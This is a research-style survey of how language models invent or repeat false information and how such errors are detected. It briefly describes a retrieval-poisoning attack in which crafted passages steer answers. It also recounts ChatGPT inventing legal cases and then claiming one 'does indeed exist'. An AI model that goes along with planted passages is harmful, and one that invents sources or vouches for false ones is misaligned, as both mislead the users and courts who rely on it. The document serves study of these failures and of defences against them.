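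The table shows how four models from 2024 did on the 115 labeled examples. The text was sufficient for 63 examples and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
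| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Better retrieval would reduce errors but not eliminate them, because every model gave some wrong answers even when the text was sufficient. When the text was insufficient, all four models abstained more often than they answered wrongly. On the larger benchmarks, wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions, especially when a question required several steps.

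Supplying passages also made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, since a model that has received the answer should give it, but models also answer when the passages don't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. That would fit the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 abstained much less often when an unhelpful passage was on the right topic.

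A system could refuse to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, but it would lose many correct answers. On the larger benchmarks, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Often they answered from memory. In other cases they guessed a yes/no question correctly, or the text supplied the one fact missing from their memory.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained an error predictor, like the one described earlier for BERT, on two inputs: whether the text was sufficient and the model's self-reported confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. For Gemma on MuSiQue, confidence alone did just as well because the model was wrong so often.

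Teaching the Mistral model to say "I don't know" worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient text. The model's abstentions then fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of the test questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers alone had eliminated abstention entirely, so the 400 examples had some effect, but far too little to offset the other 1,600.

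### Passages with a planted error

Text that supports a wrong answer is harder for a model to deal with than text that supports none. Setiawan compared the two using the same questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five were on topic but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one was a genuine passage in which a program had replaced the answer with something similar. In a passage for a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the program changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". The other four passages did not contain the answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the false one.

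The program could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and the correct response to a misleading passage was to abstain. Setiawan tried five ways of encouraging this:

| Method | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
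| Instruction to abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check of the passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the plain instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. The instruction worked because the models were looking for an answer and found none. A misleading passage does contain an answer, so the same instruction gives a model no reason to abstain. Reasoning hardly helped, presumably because the models checked whether the passages were sufficient but not whether they were true.

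The last two methods have the model answer a second time without passages. In the comparison, the system abstains if the two answers differ. In the check, a separate model looks for passages that contradict the answer from memory. Both caught most of the misleading passages. But when the passages were correct, the comparison threw out about half of the questions that a model would otherwise have answered correctly, and the check threw out 31%. The check also fails when the answer from memory contains the same error as the passage.

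Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage, and they abstained more often than they answered. Of the answers, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct despite the passage. The models had 7,980 opportunities to answer (532 questions, three models and five methods), so they repeated the planted answer in about 18% of them. Abstaining also avoids the error, so the 4.3% figure understates how often the models withstood the false passage.

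With the plain instruction, Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions but 27.9% of those from HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions usually depend on several linked facts, and Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the link, which makes the passage look inconsistent.

Setiawan did not test large models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to them. The small models could answer only 12.0% of these questions from memory, so they rarely knew anything that contradicted the planted answer. A large model would know more of the answers and could notice more of the conflicts, but it would not necessarily use what it knew. The models in *ClashEval* gave up correct answers for false ones. The percentages should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026, but the underlying difficulty probably remains, because an instruction to abstain when information is missing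 does not cover cases where the information is false.

The test also differs from an ordinary web search, which may return other passages that contradict the false one. Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Such conflicts can help a model detect an error, although it still has to select which passage to use. An attacker can make detection less likely by planting several passages. In another experiment Setiawan describes, adding five crafted passages per question to a collection produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

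### Long inputs

Many models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so users can supply whole collections of documents without searching them first and leave the model to find the relevant part. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* showed that models have trouble using information from the middle of a long input. In another early test, models had to answer a question about a single odd sentence hidden in a long text. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, argues that this test is too easy because the sentence stands out from the surrounding text.

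Roig's own test, RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts. A program uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, in which the same people and companies recur. Since the facts come first, the database already contains the answer to every question, and the program can score responses without a human or another model as judge. It can also generate new documents at any time, so models cannot have been trained on them.

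Some questions have no answer in the documents. They ask about a person or company that never appears, or about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which a model makes up an answer.

In the original test, GLM-4.6's fabrication rate rose from 10.2% with inputs of 32,000 tokens to 78.6% with 200,000. Qwen3-Next's rate seemed to fall from 40.9% to 15.2%. But the 32,000-token rates were based on only about 11 questions, which each model answered eight times, so a single question could shift a rate by about nine points. Roig suspected that the 40.9% was due to this small sample.

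A follow-up with many more questions supports that suspicion. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, also varied the temperature and reported each model's lowest rate:

| Model and test | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, original | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| GLM-4.6, follow-up | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Next, original | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
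| Qwen3-Next, follow-up | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |

GLM-4.6's increase was real, while Qwen3-Next's decrease became a small increase. GLM-4.6 also got much worse at finding facts that were in the documents. Its accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 94.8% to 57.9%, so with the longest inputs it was failing in general and not only making things up.

Most of the other models also fabricated more as the input grew, and none of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens kept its fabrication rate below 10%. But length may not be the only cause. In the original test, the shortest collection had 10 leases and the longest had 60, so longer inputs also contained more documents similar to the one in question. A test that added unrelated text instead would help separate the two effects.

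Retrieval can keep the input short, but it risks leaving out the passage that matters. That risk may be modest if the ranking is good. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, somewhat more questions came with enough text to answer them, but raising it again to 10,000 made almost no difference.

### What faithfulness scores leave out

Several public leaderboards rank models by how faithful they are to a supplied document. Vectara's leaderboard checks summaries for statements that the original does not support. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to judge whether longer responses are based on the document. Such tests can catch a model that adds unsupported claims, but a good score doesn't show how the model will respond when the document lacks the answer.

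Roig's follow-up shows how much this can matter. It tested 35 models with openly available parameters, all released by the end of 2025, so it does not cover the leading commercial models. The table gives each model's best results with 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Correct when the fact is in a document | Made up an answer when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
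| GLM-4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B are about equally good at finding facts, but Llama makes up answers nearly 15 times as often. The median model made up an answer about a quarter of the time. Size does not explain the differences well, since the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still made up answers 26.5% of the time. Models from the same family tended to have similar rates, so Roig suspected that training makes the difference.

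Tests of faithfulness also don't check whether the document is correct, so a model that repeats a planted error such as "Anne Archer" would still score well. The better a model is at following documents, the more its accuracy depends on whether the documents are right.

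## Invented sources and false premises in everyday use

Since 2023, court orders, audits of research papers and tests by journalists have documented chatbot errors in everyday use. Some answers cite sources that do not exist. Others misquote real sources, repeat outdated information, or build on a mistake in the question.

### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what followed in *Mata v. Avianca*, his order of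 June 2023.

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. Its answer gave some general background and then the conclusion he had asked for, without citing a case. He asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He had only summaries and excerpts, but he quoted from them in a brief. A colleague signed it without reading any of the decisions.

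Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted more text from ChatGPT and eventually admitted that six of the decisions did not exist.

One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges, but its docket number and correctly formatted citation belonged to other cases. It starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and continues as one by Anish Varghese, who had been denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

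The *Varghese* text also misquotes real cases. For example, it correctly cites *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision, but the words it quotes do not appear in that decision. A reader can detect an invented case by looking up its name, but has to read the decision to detect a false quotation.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. This did not verify the case, because the same model was answering again without looking anything up. Schwartz had also searched for the full decision himself and could not find it. Castel saw nothing improper in using an AI tool for assistance. He penalized the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after others had questioned whether they existed.

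### What the public tracker counts

The penalty was $5,000, according to the case's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of similar decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It had 149 cases that June and 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

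Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each decision counts once, however many errors it involves. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones.

The count cannot be turned into an error rate, mainly because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If twice as many people used it and each filing were half as likely to contain an invented case, the count would stay the same. The count also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, that the lawyers withdrew before a ruling, or that a judge ignored. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and searches, and court records are easier to get in some countries than in others. In October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 listed cases were in the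 United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

Robert's quarterly totals for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, because use of AI in legal work seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may also have become more careful, and most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, whom the survey did not cover.

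The counts for recent quarters may also be incomplete. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly totals for 2026 add up to only 1,390. Most of the other 254 are probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and he may still find more from the second half of 2026.

Search tools reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that use retrieval. These rates could be calculated because the total number of questions was known, unlike in the tracker. Ordinary web searches can also produce errors. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came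 from an AI response during an internet search.

### A $110,204 penalty

The largest US penalty in the database as of October 2026 came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations from real sources. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* breaks down the total:

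| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| 15 nonexistent cases at $500 each | $7,500.00 |
| 8 fabricated quotations at $1,000 each | $8,000.00 |
| Legal fees of the other side | $94,704.38 |
| Total | $110,204.38 |

The judge set the fine in December 2025 and the fees in March 2026. The judge took the amounts per item from an Oregon appeals court, which fines twice as much for a false quotation as for a false citation. The judge added the fees partly because a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake case might decide that the time saved is worth it.

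The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. The other side had pointed out the first two fake cases in April 2025, and the plaintiffs' next brief cited six more. Their lead lawyer then deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had been cited to support, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. The judge thought one of the plaintiffs had probably used the AI tool. The lead lawyer has since told the court that he never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed.

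Courts have been more lenient when lawyers admitted the problem quickly. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon firm that cited two fake cases. The firm promptly acknowledged them and took its own steps to correct the problem, which satisfied the court.

### References in academic writing

For academic references there are actual rates. Researchers at Deakin University had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, and then checked all 176 references. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports the results:

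| Result | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 35 | 19.9% |
| Real, but with an error such as a wrong date or page number | 64 | 36.4% |
| Real and correct | 77 | 43.8% |

According to Mallett's headline, ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time, but that figure combines the first two rows. An invented paper is a more serious problem than a wrong page number because it leaves the statement it was cited for without any evidence.

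Over 94% of the 35 invented references included a DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper online. Of these DOIs, 64% led to real papers on unrelated topics, and the rest did not work. A program that only tests whether the link opens would therefore have accepted about 21 of the invented references.

The study covers one chatbot and three mental health topics, and it measures what the chatbot wrote before anyone corrected it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined what reaches readers by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. It found that nonexistent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and it conservatively estimates 146,932 invented references for 2025.

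That equals about one in 755 of all the references in the audit. The share for 2025 alone must be higher, since the audit also covers earlier years, but it is probably far below the 19.9% in reviews written by ChatGPT. Most references in published papers do not come from a chatbot, and some authors check those that do. Editors and moderators catch only a fraction of the invented references that authors leave in, according to Yin. Invented references were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. They also tended to credit already prominent scholars, and men more than women.

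### News and public information

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31%. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%, and some answers had both kinds of problem.

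The 45% is therefore not the share of false answers, since an answer can get its facts right and still attribute a statement to a broadcaster that never made it. This is a clear case of hallucinated context, and a reader who trusts the attribution will blame the broadcaster for any error. The figure is also a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026, because the answers date from mid-2025 and the companies have since released much more capable models.

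For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested more recent models by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

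Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or failed to reflect changes in policies or figures. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An outdated answer is harder to catch than an invented source because its source may exist and contain what the chatbot reports, so the reader has to find out that something newer has replaced it.

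In a handful of cases in Full Fact's test, a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time. The chatbot may have found different web pages, the company may have updated the model, or random sampling may have produced different tokens. A chatbot can therefore pass a test that asks each question once, even if it would have failed the same test a day earlier. Full Fact used only 22 questions, so its results are better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common they are.

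### Questions that assume something untrue

A question has a false premise if it assumes something untrue. For example, Schwartz asked ChatGPT to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, which assumes such cases exist. Castel's order mentions no genuine decision of this kind. ChatGPT supplied cases that fit the request, when it could have replied that it knew of none.

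Correcting a false premise is better than declining to answer. If someone asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, a helpful reply is that none did and that the sixth film came out in 2009. To reply this way, a model has to detect the assumption, identify it as false, and correct it before answering the rest of the question.

*CREPE*, a dataset from 2022, tests the first two of these steps. Yu, Min and colleagues collected questions from an online forum where people ask for explanations and found that 25% contained a false assumption. Such questions made up only 3% of the unanswerable Google searches that Asai and Choi examined. The forum's share is probably higher because anyone who asks why something happens already assumes that it does, and people tend to ask for explanations of things they do not know well. The models of the time identified the assumptions moderately well but had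 trouble judging whether they were true.

Newer models vary widely in how often they accept false premises. In the earlier test with invented species of microbes, every question had a false premise. GPT-5-nano almost never accepted it, while a small Llama model nearly always did. But the prompt in that test offered the models a way to decline, which ordinary users seldom do.

Full Fact's results also varied with the type of question. In the ten-week test, no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But when staff asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, several models repeated misinformation, as Full Fact (2026) reported in August. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles about the claims. Long-running political controversies have produced many corrections that a model can learn from or find by searching, but a new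 fake image may have only one or two, and the posts that spread it may be easier to find.

### How readers judge the answers

An invented source does harm only if someone believes it. Schwartz told the court that the cases had seemed authentic because they had captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts. Castel did not fully believe Schwartz's account of when his doubts began, but agreed that the decisions superficially resembled real ones. Language models easily produce text that looks authentic, whether or not its content is true.

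People can miss errors in well-formed answers even when they are looking for them. In one study, people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds and relied more on superficial cues as the tasks became denser. They then found well-formed wrong answers credible.

Warnings may do little to change how much people trust a chatbot. In an experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how credible they found its information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Their existing attitudes mattered more. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, participants trusted a scientist more than the chatbot, so they were not simply accepting whatever it wrote. Both experiments measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

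In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people tools for checking a chatbot's answers and found that many still relied on the chatbot. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's tone was warm. Whether someone verified an answer depended largely on the person, since some always checked and others never did. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, possibly because a second source exposes errors or because people who look for one are already more careful.

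## Detecting wrong answers without knowing the right ones

Benchmarks come with reference answers, but chatbot users usually have nothing to compare a reply with. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that an answer is wrong. A detector can ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes, check the answer against a passage, or examine the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes as it processes and generates text. Each approach misses some errors, and the benchmarks that compare detectors also have flaws.

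### Asking the model again

A model that has learned a fact should state it consistently, while invented details are likely to differ between attempts. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use this to check long answers. Their method needs only the model's text, not its probabilities. The best version has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, with more randomness in the choice of tokens.
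3. A language model judges whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5.
4. The average of the 20 judgments is the sentence's score. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up.

The test of SelfCheckGPT used 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that contain an error. Random flagging would score 73.0. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5.

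Checking an article against 20 extra ones took about 160 judgments, because the articles averaged eight sentences. With four extra articles instead of 20, the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole articles fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

For short answers, the main difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which GPT-3.5 judges. The simplest version of semantic entropy is then

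SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose the question is where a little-known composer was born, and the model answers Vienna five times, Graz three times and Linz twice. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers naming ten different cities would give an entropy of 2.30 nats. If all ten answers are Vienna, however they are worded, Vienna's share is 1 and the entropy is 0.

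These numbers don't depend on where the composer was born. If the birthplace was Salzburg, ten answers of "Vienna" would still have an entropy of 0, and the error would go undetected.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, without giving the models passages. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's vectors. These scores include the consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect, so it probably does better on the varying errors it is meant for.

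Grouping can also cause false alarms. A model asked when BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer. Grouping also requires more computation. Ten answers require 18 judgments of whether one answer implies another if they all agree, and up to 90 if they all differ.

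### Checking each claim against a passage

If the answer is supposed to come from a passage, a detector can compare the two. It splits the answer into sentences or single claims, then uses an entailment model or a general language model to check whether the passage supports each one. An entailment model is a classifier trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

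Suppose a lease says that either party may end it with two months' notice. The lease implies the claim "The notice period is two months", contradicts "The notice period is three months", and neither implies nor contradicts "Notice must be in writing". A faithfulness check should flag the last two claims, since the lease supports neither.

The choice of formula matters here. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT ignores the "neither" option and computes

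P(contradiction) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_e) + e^(z_c)),

where z_c and z_e are the model's scores for contradiction and implication. As in BERT's softmax, only the difference between the scores counts. If the lease does not mention written notice, both scores may be very low, but the formula still turns them into a probability that can fall on either side of 50%.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 sampled articles with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The second results column in the table covers a harder task, finding completely invented sentences in articles that were not entirely invented. Random flagging would score 29.7 on this task.

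| Method | Sentences with any error | Completely invented sentences | Correlation with human ratings of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's token probabilities, best variant | 87.5 | 38.9 | 0.58 |
| Entailment model, 20 samples | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| Entailment model, Wikipedia paragraph | 91.2 | 48.1 | 0.79 |
| Language model, 20 samples | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |
| Language model, Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 | 0.86 |

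With the language model as judge, the Wikipedia paragraph worked better on all three measures and needed only about eight judgments per article instead of 160. If a reliable text is available, comparing the answer with it is therefore more accurate than asking the model again and takes less computation.

Often there is no such text. Alansari and Luqman (2026) point out in *HalluScore* that checks against retrieved documents depend heavily on the documents' quality and coverage. Such a check also passes an answer that repeats an error in the passage, as do the faithfulness scores described earlier.

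### Reading the model's activations

A model may compute a sign that something is wrong without expressing it in the answer. Researchers look for such signs with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's vectors. A simple probe computes

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where h is a vector from the model, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory Unanswerablity*, trained such probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, each with a passage, using the final vector of the first token the model generated. The table shows F1 scores for recognizing unanswerable questions with an 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5. The last row is calculated from the number of unanswerable questions in each test.

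| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Model's replies, prompt mentions unanswerable questions | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the model answered most of the unanswerable questions, yet a probe on its vectors distinguished them fairly well from the answerable ones. The evidence is strongest for SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, where the probe scored at least 20 points more than labeling every question unanswerable would. The probe's score of 86.1 on Natural Questions is weaker evidence because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable.

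Mentioning unanswerable questions in the prompt worked about as well as the probe and needed no training, but it lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the three models tested.

To find out whether a model uses this information, Slobodkin and colleagues removed it from the first token's vector in another model, Flan-UL2. The model's F1 for recognizing unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the information does affect its replies. But exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the procedure probably removed something else the model needed.

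Probes can also work while the model is still writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented name or other entity. An entity's score is the highest of its tokens' scores. If the three tokens of an invented city's name scored 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the city would score 0.7. The probe adds little computation because it reads vectors the model produces anyway.

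The main weakness of probes is that they need labeled examples and may not work on other data. Three studies from 2026 tested this. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* predict errors from small sets of neurons, the individual units of the network. In *Grounding Probes*, a separate "observer" model reads the answer, and the probe uses the observer's vectors, so it can check text from any model.

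| Study | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.811 |
| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.721 |
| | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.868 |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | One of six subject areas | Same area | 0.783 |
| | One of six subject areas | Another area | 0.563 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval, question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
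| | RAGTruth | HaluEval, dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| | RAGTruth | HaluEval, summaries | 0.643–0.704 |

The two neuron studies seem to disagree. In one, a probe trained on TriviaQA did better on biomedical questions from BioASQ than on TriviaQA itself. In the other, probes did little better than chance outside their own subject area. The first result is partly due to errors on BioASQ being easier to detect, since a probe trained on BioASQ scored 0.969 there. But the TriviaQA probe also transferred well to NQ-Open, where it slightly outperformed the probe trained on that dataset (0.702). All three datasets consist of factual questions, which may be more alike than the six subject areas in the other study.

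A probe may not transfer well to new data, even for the same task. RAGTruth includes summaries, but the probes' scores still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 when they were moved to HaluEval's summaries.

A simpler classifier may transfer better to new datasets. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) subtracts the model's average vector for answerable questions from its average for unanswerable ones, then measures how far a new question's vector points in the resulting direction. The best trained classifier did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but this method did better on others. Pushing the model's vectors in this direction also made the model abstain.

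Moving a probe to another model is even harder. In a small pilot with three models of about 8 billion parameters, *CHORD* (2026) found that trained detectors fell to nearly chance when applied to another model's vectors. The vectors had the same length, but the same position may hold different information in different models. Users of a closed chatbot can't apply a probe to it because they can't access its vectors.

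### A refusal that a familiar name can suppress

A probe can detect signs in a model's vectors that an answer may be wrong, but it can't show why the model answers anyway. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) proposes a mechanism for questions about people. The researchers built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how the features strengthened or suppressed one another.

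In the researchers' account, the model declines by default. Features associated with being unable to answer are active when a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress the refusal. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

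The same mechanism could explain some ordinary errors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a correct title.

The Batkin experiment is good evidence that these features can cause an invented answer. It does not show how many everyday errors arise this way, because the researchers chose a few short prompts and one model. Their copy of the model captures only part of its computation, and they report that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The account also does not cover the wrong choices between scientists described earlier, which models made even when they had learned both relevant facts.

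This work offers an explanation but not yet a practical detector. Analyzing even a short prompt took hours of human work. A detector based on it would have to identify cases where a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is missing.

### How labels change a detector's score

To score a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. They usually have a program compare each answer with the dataset's reference answer, and errors in this comparison can make a poor detector look good.

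One common program, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, and computes an F1 score from it. Many studies count an answer as wrong if the score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris." Only one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.29. These studies would label the correct answer a hallucination. The one-word answer "Paris" would pass, so a detector that only flags long answers can score well.

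*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that rules based on answer length rivaled complex detectors. It then rescored several detectors using GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average AUROC over three datasets for answers from two small models. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal vectors vary between repeated answers.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, GPT labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, GPT labels |
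|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

For both models, Eigenscore beat semantic entropy with the ROUGE-L labels but lost to it with the GPT labels. The largest drop was for token probabilities on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%.

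The GPT labels are also flawed because they count refusals as hallucinations. A detector's score can therefore improve when it flags "I don't know", which no user would mistake for a fact.

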